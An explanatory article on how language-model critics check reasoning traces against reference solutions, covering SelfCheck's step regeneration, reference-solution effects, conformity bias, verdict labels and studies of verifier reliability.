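# Checking a model's reasoning against a reference solution: critic prompts that ask about agreement and difference separately

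## What it means to check reasoning against a reference solution

A large language model answering a mathematics or physics question usually writes out its working before giving a final answer. This working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. Models produce it mainly because it improves their answers, but somebody else can also read it and look for mistakes.

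The checker is very often another language model, called a critic or judge. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) contrast critics with classifiers, which are fast but output only a score for each step or answer, without reasons. A critic writes its assessment in words, which takes more computation but gives a person something to inspect. Critics can also work from a prompt alone, without special training, so their assessments depend a good deal on what the prompt asks.

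The prompt contains the problem and the worked answer. It often also contains a reference solution, which is a worked solution that whoever set up the check assumes is correct.

### The final answer and the steps

The simplest check compares only the final answer with a key. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most published "reasoning" scores for relying on this check, because a model can reach a right answer from memory or by a shortcut and get the same score as it would by reasoning correctly. The check may not be possible for proofs, since a problem that begins "prove that" has no final answer to compare.

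Checking the steps means judging whether each line is correct. This is much harder than checking the final answer, for people as well as models. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the working contained an error, and 43% on which step contained the first error.

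A small problem shows how the two checks can give different results. In a sample prompt from *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys a bag of 12, and bakes 5 into a pie. How many are left? The answer is 17. Here are five possible worked answers.

| Worked answer | Conclusion | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 20 is 10. 10 + 12 = 22. 22 − 5 = 17. | right | right |
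| The bag adds 12 and the pie takes 5, a net gain of 7. Leo kept 10, and 10 + 7 = 17. | right | right, by another route |
| The bag and the pie make a net gain of 7. Leo's sister has 10, so Leo has 10 + 7 = 17. | right | wrong |
| Half of 20 is 10. 10 + 12 = 22. 22 − 5 = 16. | wrong | wrong in the last step |
| Half of 20 is 10. 10 + 12 = 22. The answer is 22. | wrong | every sum is right, but the pie is missing |

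The answer that counts the sister's apples reaches 17 only because the half Leo gave away equals the half he kept. If he had given her a quarter, the same reasoning would produce 12 instead of the correct 22.

Right answers with a false step in the working are not rare in real output. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that three frontier models had written to 79 difficult physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions both the answer and the working were sound, and in 83 the answer was wrong. The remaining 24 had the right answer but a false step in the working, which is nearly one in six of all the right answers. None of the 83 wrong answers came with sound working, as one would expect in a derivation, because if every step is true and follows, and the last one answers the question, the conclusion cannot be wrong.

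Outside derivations, a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps or a wrong answer through sound ones. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied answers that models reasoned out from supplied documents, with every step labelled by humans. Of the traces with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, while some traces with every step supported reached a wrong one. Pham and colleagues built the test set from traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the 49.5% is not an estimate of the everyday rate. It does show that a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning in the cases that automatic judges find hard.

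### What one can ask of a step

"Is this step all right?" is a vague question. Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers had used it to mean several different things, and grouped these meanings into four categories.

A step is factual if it is true to the problem as stated or to the world. A step that gives Einstein's birth year as 1789 is not factual if the document provided gives 1879. A step is valid if it follows from the earlier steps without a logical or arithmetical error. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains the 42. Annotators disagree a lot about coherence because people differ over what a writer may leave out. A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct final answer.

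The survey collects evidence against the assumption, made in early work, that useful steps are mostly valid. Models write steps that are logically wrong but still lead to the right answer, as in the example of the sister's apples, and evaluators that combine validity and utility do better than evaluators that use either alone.

Utility also has two definitions. The narrow one counts a step as useful if it follows the ground-truth solution, so with only one reference solution, a good step from another method would count as no progress. The broader one requires only the answer key, and estimates how likely the step is to lead to the correct answer by letting a model continue from that point many times and counting how often it succeeds.

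Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a trace's validity, meaning whether its reasoning is sound, from its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what the model relied on to produce the answer. A critic can assess validity by reading the text, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model that wrote it, such as changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Where a reference comes from and what it adds

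Some references come from experts. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written solutions to 145 problems from six major competitions, with official solutions where they existed. Other references come with a dataset, and those need some caution. Yeadon and colleagues drew their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 99 they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible, and they corrected these answers before testing any critic.

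A model can also write the reference. Lin and colleagues had the judge solve the problem first, then compare the answer under review with its own. On one broad multiple-choice benchmark, this beat ordinary judging once the judge could answer more than about half of the questions itself. The risk is that a judge with a wrong answer will mark down a correct one for failing to match. Other variants stay closer to the answer under review. *SelfCheck*, a method from 2023, has a model redo one step at a time, and *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tests a corrected version of the student's solution as the reference.

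A reference answer is only a value, such as 17, so it is useful only for checking the conclusion. A reference solution also shows one way to reach that value.

Ma and colleagues tested how much a reference solution helps by giving the same critics different materials and comparing their marks, on a scale of 0 to 7, with those of human experts. With only the problem and general instructions, OpenAI's o3 model was off by 1.68 points on average. Adding a reference solution reduced this to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96. The benefit of the solution alone depended heavily on the critic. DeepSeek-R1's average error fell only from 2.84 to 2.74.

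Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the critic's errors were mostly marks that were too high. On proofs that experts had scored between 0 and 2, o3 with no context gave 1.7 points too many on average. On good proofs, though, the critic that had the reference and the marking scheme gave the higher marks. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that a critic without them struggles to tell how far a proof has got. That seems right to me, and it fits the apple example, where "10 + 12 = 22" looks fine to a reader who doesn't know that the solution still has to deal with the pie.

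*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gives indirect evidence that a reference solution helps cheap models judge proofs. With a reference solution in the prompt, a cheap open model agreed with human pass/fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 olympiad proofs, against 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of the price. An earlier study without references had found cheap judges roughly 10% behind. Grayzel infers that the reference leaves the judge less work to do, but other differences between the two studies may have contributed to the change.

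A reference solution helps only if the critic uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and had judges grade strictly by those answers. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it kept relying on what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in at least one stronger model.

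### With and without a reference

In reference-free checking, the critic sees only the problem and the worked answer, so it must judge on its own whether each step holds. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) reports that simply asking a model to check its own reasoning works badly because the model approves nearly everything. In reference-based checking, the critic also sees a reference solution, so part of the job becomes comparison. A system can also use both methods. *RefGrader* (2025), which grades competition proofs, looks for errors directly and also for contradictions with the most similar reference solution.

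Comparing an answer with a correct reference solution has limits even when the critic makes no mistakes. If the reference contradicts the answer's conclusion, the answer is wrong somewhere, but the contradiction does not show where. If the conclusions agree, the answer's conclusion is right, but its steps may still be wrong. The method also requires a reference solution, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) points out that competitions routinely produce them, whereas a referee reviewing a new theorem has none.

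A reference also shows only one method, and most reasoning problems can be solved in several ways. An alternative solution is a correct solution that uses a different method from the reference. The difference may be slight, as in *Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which produced alternative solutions to school word problems by writing the conventional working as a single expression and rearranging it. In the apples problem, this changes (20 ÷ 2 + 12) − 5 to 20 ÷ 2 + (12 − 5), which is the "net gain of 7" answer in the table. Alternatives may also use a different idea. One of the competition solutions in Ma and colleagues' collection proves its key lemma twice, once with Rolle's theorem from calculus and once with Descartes' rule for counting the roots of a polynomial.

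Ma and colleagues told their human graders to give valid alternative solutions full credit. Critics do this less reliably, and their lower accuracy on alternative solutions than on conventional ones is called conformity bias.

### Two questions in place of one

In this design, the critic answers two separate questions. The first is whether the reference supports the answer's conclusion, contradicts it, or has no bearing on it. The second is whether the answer's reasoning differs from the reference's. A "yes" to the second question means only that the reasoning is different, and doesn't indicate whether it is good.

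The three-way wording of the first question comes from the comparison stage of *SelfCheck*. The second question is a response to conformity bias. Pairing them is design reasoning based on published work, and the pair is not a named method with its own body of results.

The case for asking about agreement and difference separately rests on how critics perform when given a single question. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models whether each of their physics solutions contained an error, first without the reference answer and then with it. The second prompt warned that a correct final answer does not imply sound reasoning. Average accuracy, weighted so that guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But the gain in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Where the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the share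 flagged fell by 8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3, so there was no sign of improvement. That group has only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label himself for 16 of them, so the estimate is rough.

A follow-up by Yeadon and colleagues with seven of the models gives stronger evidence, because it kept the working fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt certified as correct. When the prompt certified the solution's own wrong conclusion, flagging fell by 66 points. When it certified a false answer to a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the model located the supposed error in a step of the reasoning, though the reasoning had no errors.

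A critic asked about a solution's reasoning may compare final answers instead, and its reply won't reveal this. The solution that counts the sister's apples reaches the correct answer, 17, through an incorrect line, so the verdict "correct" is accurate only for the final answer.

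## SelfCheck: solving each step again and comparing

The simplest way to have a language model check its own work is to show it the finished solution and ask whether the reasoning is correct. This barely worked when Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 ChatGPT solutions for each of six datasets, half of them valid and half containing a mistake, and asked ChatGPT to check each one. With two worked examples in the prompt, it approved 98% of the valid solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 98% of the flawed ones. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it approved every solution, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. It did best on questions about dates, where it caught 26% of the flawed solutions.

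Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material was distracting the model, since most of what comes before a step in a long solution is unrelated to it. They had the model write its solutions in a format where every fact has a number and every step names the facts it uses. The checker then saw one step at a time and only the facts that step named. On GSM8K it caught 84% of the flawed solutions instead of 2%, but approved 84% of the valid ones instead of 98%. However, this checker only works on solutions written in that format.

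Models also had trouble finding mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave five models 2,186 solutions to simple tasks, such as alphabetizing words, and asked for the first wrong step. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on four of the five tasks, so ambiguity can't explain the low scores. When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was, it could usually repair the solution.

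### Four calls for one step

SelfCheck makes use of that difference. Miao and colleagues wanted a method that would work on ordinary solutions, without a special format, worked examples or training. (SelfCheckGPT, despite its name, is a separate 2023 method that looks for invented facts by sampling several replies to one prompt and seeing where they disagree.)

SelfCheck suggests that direct checking failed partly because the model has to do three things at once, which are to work out what a step is doing, find the facts it relies on, and judge it. Training text also contains much less checking than solving, and a model checking its own step may well repeat the mistake it made when writing it. SelfCheck therefore has the model do the step again and compare the new result with the original. It treats everything before the step as correct and tests only whether the step follows.

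The paper's main example asks for the area inside the curve formed by the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. The solution writes z as x + yi and correctly reaches 6x = x² + y². Step 5 completes the square incorrectly and gets (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4. The equation should be (x − 3)² + y² = 9, because the number to subtract from x is half of 6. The solution then reads off a radius of 3/2 and gives the area as 9π/4 instead of 9π.

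SelfCheck tests step 5 with four calls to the model:

1. **Target extraction.** The model sees the question and the solution up to step 5, and says in one sentence what step 5 does, without copying it. It replies that the step completes the square to put the equation in the standard form of a circle.
2. **Information collection.** The model sees a numbered list of the sentences in the question and the earlier steps, along with step 5, and says which of them step 5 directly follows from. It names step 4.
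3. **Step regeneration.** The model receives the target and the contents of step 4, and carries out the target. It gets (x − 3)² + y² = 9.
4. **Result comparison.** The model sees the new step and the original, compares their key points, and says whether the new one supports, contradicts or is not directly related to the original's conclusion. The prompt tells it to watch for differences in the numbers. It replies that they contradict each other, since the centres and radii differ.

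An optional extra call lists what the variables stand for, so that the model doesn't have to infer their meanings when it regenerates the step. The third verdict covers steps with several valid results, such as simplifying an equation, where a mismatch doesn't show whether the original step is wrong.

Each of the four calls starts without the earlier exchanges in its context. In a single conversation, the model would see the original step 5 while redoing the work and could simply copy it. The target is limited to one sentence for the same reason. A fuller description might mention the 3/2, and the model would then see the wrong answer while solving the step.

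Lin and colleagues' judge applies the same idea to a whole answer by solving the problem before comparing answers. Ask-Before-Detection also generates its own reference.

SelfCheck compares the conclusions of the original and regenerated steps. This helps in the circle example, because the regenerated working is clumsy. The model writes that it will add and subtract 9 on the right-hand side, but does so on both sides and then jumps to the correct equation. But a faulty step with a correct result can also pass. In the apple problem, for example, the faulty solution reaches 17 by counting the sister's apples. If the model describes the target as finding how many apples Leo has left, the regenerated step will probably count Leo's own apples, also get 17, and so support the faulty step.

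### From verdicts to a score

Once every step has a verdict, SelfCheck combines them into a score w between 0 and 1 for the whole solution:

w = 2 · sigmoid(−1·C − 0.3·U)

Here C is the number of steps with the verdict "contradicts", U is the number with the verdict "not directly related", and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. A solution with neither verdict therefore scores 1. A single unrelated verdict lowers the score to about 0.85, and a single contradiction lowers it to about 0.54. With one contradiction and two unrelated verdicts, the sum in the brackets is −1.6 and the score is about 0.34.

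The formula doesn't include the number of supporting verdicts. Including it would give a long solution a higher score just for having more steps, and Miao and colleagues note that shorter solutions are generally preferable for a given question and model.

Length also matters because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Tyen and colleagues compared asking one question about a whole solution with asking a separate question about each step. Models that answered step by step found more of the mistakes but were also much more likely to report one in a sound solution. If a checker wrongly contradicts 5% of sound steps, a correct ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of at least one contradiction. This is a good reason to use a score that falls gradually, so that one contradiction isn't enough to reject a solution.

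However, the score can't distinguish a fatal error from a single false alarm. In the circle example, the steps after step 5 follow correctly from the false equation, so they should pass. The solution would then have one contradiction and score 0.54, the same as a correct solution with one false alarm.

The score is mainly used for voting. The model writes several solutions to a question, and each solution counts toward its final answer with a weight of w. Suppose two solutions to the apple problem give 16 and score 0.34 each, while a third gives 17 and scores 1. The weighted vote picks 17, by 1 to 0.68, whereas a majority vote would pick 16.

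### What the experiments found

Miao and colleagues tested SelfCheck on GSM8K, MathQA (a multiple-choice set at about middle-school level) and part of MATH. GPT-3.5 wrote and checked up to ten solutions per question, and the weighted vote beat the majority vote on all three datasets, whatever the number of solutions. GPT-4 was expensive at the time, so comparisons with it used 500 questions from each dataset and two solutions per question.

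With only two solutions, a majority vote amounts to picking at random whenever they disagree. Checking can therefore change the result only when one solution is right and the other is wrong. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, shows how often SelfCheck picked the correct solution in those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Dataset | Solutions by | Checked by | Majority vote | SelfCheck | Right pick in mixed pairs |
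|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 61% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 48% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 62% |
| MathQA | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 64.6% | 70% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 78.3% | 80.9% | 74% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 76% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 38.0% | 59% |
| MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 51.3% | 67% |
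| MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 47.9% | 48.9% | 55% |

SelfCheck does better than guessing in nearly every case, but not by much. GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own GSM8K solutions, but there was little to gain, because only 8.2% of those questions (about 41 of the 500) had one right and one wrong solution.

The score can also be used to filter out solutions below a threshold. On MathQA, 59.4% of GPT-3.5's solutions were correct before filtering. Raising the threshold increased this to 82.2% among the solutions that passed, but also rejected more correct ones.

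Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler versions on 100 MathQA questions to find out which parts of the design mattered. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct solutions that a version accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects.

| Version | What the model does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Global check | judges the whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Single-stage check | judges each step, with the question and all earlier steps in view | 57.2% |
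| Error check, no example | judges each step, with only the collected information in view | 63.1% |
| Error check, one example | the same, with a detailed worked example | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | regenerates each step from the collected information and compares | 66.7% |

Miao and colleagues take the last three rows as support for regenerating steps over judging them. But SelfCheck beats the better error check by only 2.5 points, on 100 questions and with no margin of error given. The score rises more, from 57.2% to 63.1%, when the model still judges steps directly but sees only the relevant information and has a prompt that also names the kinds of error to look for. Much of SelfCheck's advantage may therefore come from the second call, which collects that information.

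Later work supports this. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models pick out the earlier steps that each step depends on, then judge that step with only those in view. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B found more than 96% of the necessary steps on all four datasets. With this method, its accuracy at labelling steps rose from 71.4% to 81.9% on GSM8K and from 69.8% to 75.5% on MATH. But its accuracy on MATH solutions with a correct final answer fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, because it marked many more sound steps as wrong.

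Unlike SelfCheck, Mukherjee and colleagues also used a program to follow these links forward from a false step and mark every later step that depends on it. When Llama saw the full solution, it recognized only 12% of these dependent steps in wrong GSM8K solutions. Following the links raised this to 58%. In the circle example, this method would mark the radius and the area as well as step 5.

### Whether a fresh attempt repeats the old mistake

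Miao and colleagues also hoped that regenerating each step would make the checker's errors less correlated with those in the original solution. A critic that reads a faulty step may make the same mistake, while a model that solves the step again might not. Lower correlation matters because the regenerated step can also be wrong.

If the original step is right and the regenerated one is wrong, they disagree and SelfCheck raises a false alarm. If both are wrong in the same way, they agree and SelfCheck misses the error. If they are wrong in different ways, SelfCheck correctly flags the original step, but the regenerated step can't be used as a correction.

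Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps and gets 100 wrong, then regenerates them and again gets 100 wrong. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, about 10 of the new mistakes fall on steps that were already wrong and 90 on steps that were right. Assuming the comparison is accurate, SelfCheck catches at least 90 of the 100 original mistakes and raises about 90 false alarms. If the model makes the same mistakes both times, SelfCheck catches nothing and raises no false alarms. The method relies on the mistakes being independent, but independent mistakes also cause nearly as many false alarms as real catches.

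The SelfCheck paper's evidence for less correlated errors is weak. Miao and colleagues point to the rows where GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions better than GPT-4 did, and suggest that using two different models made the errors less alike. The difference is 1.2 points on GSM8K, or six questions out of 500, and one or two questions on MathQA. On MATH, GPT-4 was the better checker. Even if the differences were larger, we couldn't learn much about regeneration from these rows, because switching models is a different change from hiding the original step.

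*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence that the problem is real. It covers 37 models and nine sets of problems, and measures how much more often a solution is correct if the checker has accepted it. This gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked other models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. It was also smaller when the checker's own solutions were more like those of the model it was checking. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

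*Verification Mirage* (2026) examines whether models accept their own errors just because those errors are hard to spot. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged every wrong answer from all six. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors. All six still accepted their own errors more often than those of other models. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports a larger gap without that adjustment. The reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed solutions to riddles, compared with 44.1% of another model's.

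In all three studies, the checker read the answer and judged it directly. The studies show why someone would want a check that is independent of the answer's author, but they don't test whether regeneration provides one. A test would regenerate steps that humans had marked as wrong and count how often the same wrong result came back. Miao and colleagues don't report such a count.

### Self-checking since 2023

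Some models still approve nearly everything. Llama 3.1 70B is hardly better as a checker than ChatGPT was in 2023. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), it accepted all 385 correct solutions and 100 of the 115 wrong ones on 500 problems from MATH.

Strong reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, do much better. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps from three leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. They scored critics by the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on incorrect ones, so a critic that approves everything scores zero. GPT-5 scored 85.8, and GPT-4.1, an older model without that kind of reasoning, scored 24.7. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the incorrect ones. The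 test is stricter than SelfCheck's because a step also counts as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake.

Results from 2026 on the same test are more mixed. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it caught only 62.5% of the incorrect steps. All three models have newer successors, but a capable critic in 2026 could still miss more than a third of the errors in olympiad proofs. That is far better than approving everything, but it isn't reliable. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that reasoning models catch errors better on easier problems, and that errors from capable authors remain hard for them to detect.

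Some checkers lean towards rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, describes a trained scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

A separate self-check also adds less than it did in 2023, because reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this is why the newer models gained almost nothing from checking their own finished work. Some of this self-checking works, and *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that models could often still reach the correct answer after arithmetic mistakes were inserted partway through their reasoning.

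Training can also produce a better checker. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that explicit practice made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to solutions by other models.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that critics tended to repeat the calculation in the step under review and then approve it. To train a critic that avoided this, they had a large model write two critiques of each step. The second either tested the step in a different way or looked for flaws in the first critique. They merged each pair into one long critique and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 4,500 solutions annotated this way. Its average score on six tests of finding the first error rose from 34.1 to 54.1. Further training, with rewards for correct judgments, raised it to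 67.1, above GPT-4o's 58.2.

SelfCheck and DeepCritic both try to keep a model from echoing the step it is checking. SelfCheck hides the original step, while DeepCritic leaves it in view and teaches the critic to approach it from another angle. Seeing the step also lets the critic examine its reasoning, which SelfCheck can miss because it compares conclusions.

In Reasoning Jury, Wang and colleagues' method, several critics independently read the solution and list the defects they find, giving the step, severity and evidence for each. The critics then debate their lists, moderated by another model that sees the debate but not the problem or the solution. In a version that uses less compute, a single model reads everything and merges the lists.

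The jurors can all be runs of the same model. Three independent runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, scored 82.3 together on the olympiad proofs, 13 points more than the best of the three alone. Three runs of a weaker model gained almost 12 points. The juries caught more errors, while the share of their flags that were right changed little. This suggests that a single reading misses many errors by chance, and that another reading by the same model may catch them. That gives some support to SelfCheck's use of fresh calls. However, the jurors were reading other models' solutions, and a model checking its own solution could still tend to miss the mistakes it made when writing it, even if its misses vary between readings. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that together they were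 worth about two independent votes.

Combining the readings by counting only the steps that a majority of jurors flagged scored roughly 9 to 26 points below debate, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps. Pooling every flag did almost as well as debate, and better in two of the six juries tested. For 200 solutions, the three-run jury cost $12.35 and one reading by Opus 4.6 cost $79.13, but the jury scored nearly nine points higher.

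Wang and colleagues also tested whether a jury's comments help a model improve its solutions. They took 877 solutions in which a jury had found defects, all written by another open model for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of these, 57.6% already had the right answer. When the model tried again, given only the steps the jury had flagged, 71.2% had the right answer. This rose to 76.2% when the model was also given the jury's explanation of what was wrong with each step and how serious it was.

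## The first question: does the reference support, contradict or have no bearing on the answer?

For the first question, a critic can reuse SelfCheck's comparison prompt, with the reference solution in place of the regenerated step and the whole answer in place of the original step. The prompt by Miao and colleagues leaves the three verdicts unexplained, but exact definitions are possible:

- The reference supports a conclusion if, assuming the reference is correct, the conclusion must be correct too.
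- The reference contradicts a conclusion if the two cannot both be correct.
- The reference is unrelated to a conclusion if, even assuming the reference is correct, the conclusion could be right or wrong.

Suppose the reference for the apple problem concludes that Leo has 17 apples left.

| The answer's conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Leo has 17 apples | supports |
| Leo has 34 ÷ 2 apples | supports |
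| Leo has more than 10 apples | supports |
| Leo has 16 apples | contradicts |
| At least four of the apples are green | unrelated |

The third row depends on the direction of the question, which matters for support but not for contradiction. If Leo has 17 apples, he has more than 10, but knowing that he has more than 10 doesn't tell us that he has 17.

The verdict also concerns only the conclusion. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test set for judges that have a reference answer, includes a question about how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The reference answer is 12. One solution correctly finds six positive integers and six negative ones, then gives 6 as its final answer. The verdict is "contradicts", even though nearly all of the solution's text agrees with the reference. The solution that counts the sister's apples gets "supports" despite a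 false line.

### Similar labels in other fields

Natural language inference, a standard task in language research, uses almost the same labels. A system reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. Fact checking uses similar labels for whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't provide enough information to judge it.

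These labels are close to those used in language inference, which also describe how one text bears on the other. But in language inference, the two texts need not answer the same question. "The area is 9π" and "the area is 9π/4" conflict only if both are about the same region. A reference and an answer share a question, which settles what both are about. Language inference also labels only the relation between the texts, whereas a critic's user wants to know whether the answer is right.

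In fact checking, the evidence may be incomplete, and a further search may find what is missing, whereas a reference solution is supposed to settle the question already. Fact-checking evidence can also conflict, so some datasets have a fourth label for this case. That label is unnecessary for a sound reference solution but would be needed for one whose working and final line disagree.

### From "contradicts" to "wrong"

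An answer that contradicts the reference may still be correct, because the reference may be wrong, the question may have more than one correct answer, or the critic may have misread one or both texts.

MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions for comparing chatbots, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (*No Free Labels*, 2025) checked the 40 answers to mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the right formula, ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|, but calculates the middle term, (−1)(3 − 0), as +3 instead of −3. The terms then cancel, giving an area of 0 and the conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so this reference contradicts every correct answer.

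Such faults are common enough to matter. Yeadon and colleagues had to correct several in their physics questions. *Checking the Checkers* cites estimates that 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, are faulty, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of step-by-step judgments.

The second premise fails in a VerifyBench question about the difference between the number of apples Zoe picked (five) and the number she left on the tree (six). The reference answer is 1, and a model answered −1, because 5 − 6 = −1. The judge, one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, rejected this as a mismatch. The human annotators accepted it because the question doesn't specify which number to subtract from which.

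The third premise can fail for people as well as models. Another VerifyBench question asks for the possible values of a hyperbola's eccentricity, a number that describes its shape. The reference gives a minimum of (√5 + 1)/2, and the answer under review gives √((3 + √5)/2). Squaring the first expression gives (6 + 2√5)/4, which is (3 + √5)/2, so the two are equal, at about 1.618. The gpt-oss judge worked this out and accepted the answer. The human label marks the answer wrong, so the benchmark counts the judge's correct verdict as an error.

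In *AutoVerifier* (2026), reviewers similarly sorted 80 cases in which a judge disagreed with a benchmark's label. They attributed each disagreement either to a true error by the judge or to one of three causes that were not the judge's fault: an ambiguous reference, several valid answers, or a probable fault in the label or reference.

Concluding that an answer is right because the reference supports it requires fewer assumptions than concluding that it is wrong because the reference contradicts it. Both conclusions require a correct reference and a critic that reads accurately, but only the second requires that the question have no other correct answers.

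### What the third verdict is for

SelfCheck's example for the third verdict was simplifying an equation, which can end in several valid forms. In the circle problem, 6x = x² + y² can become x² − 6x + y² = 0 or (x − 3)² + y² = 9. These are equivalent, so a critic that does the algebra can still answer "supports". The third verdict is needed more when two results are independent. If a line in the reference gives the circle's centre as (3, 0) and a line in the answer gives its radius as 3, neither line supports or contradicts the other.

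A critic might also reply "unrelated" because it can't work out whether two expressions are equal, even though the reference does settle the matter. The prompt needs a separate "cannot tell" reply to distinguish this case from one where the reference has no bearing on the answer.

The third verdict, "unrelated", should be rarer when comparing whole answers to the same question. It fits an answer that breaks off before reaching a conclusion or that addresses a different question. Neither solves the problem, so "unrelated" shouldn't count as a pass.

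A critic limited to yes or no has to assign unclear cases to one or the other. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Its judge prompt for reasoning problems allows only "correct" or "incorrect" and adds, "In the unclear cases output 'incorrect'". This avoids unusable replies, but the count of incorrect answers then includes unclear ones as well as wrong ones.

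Human labels have the same problem. In one VerifyBench puzzle, Julius is a frog and another frog is white, and the reference answer is that Julius is white too, which the reader has to infer. A model replied that his colour can't be determined, and this was labelled "wrong". In a nearly identical puzzle about a lion called Lily, a model replied that she might be yellow like the other lions, but that the text doesn't say so. This was labelled "correct", although it didn't commit to a colour either.

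Krumdick and colleagues let their annotators choose "not sure", then removed the 13% of cases without a clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect". This makes the test cleaner, but it excludes many of the cases where a third verdict might help.

A model may not use all the verdicts it is offered. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave fact-checking judges four labels: supports, refutes, conflicting and not enough information. The prompt included a detailed explanation of "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and three examples. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four current models still chose "supports" or "refutes" between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time. They also chose one of these two labels at a similar rate when the evidence was insufficient.

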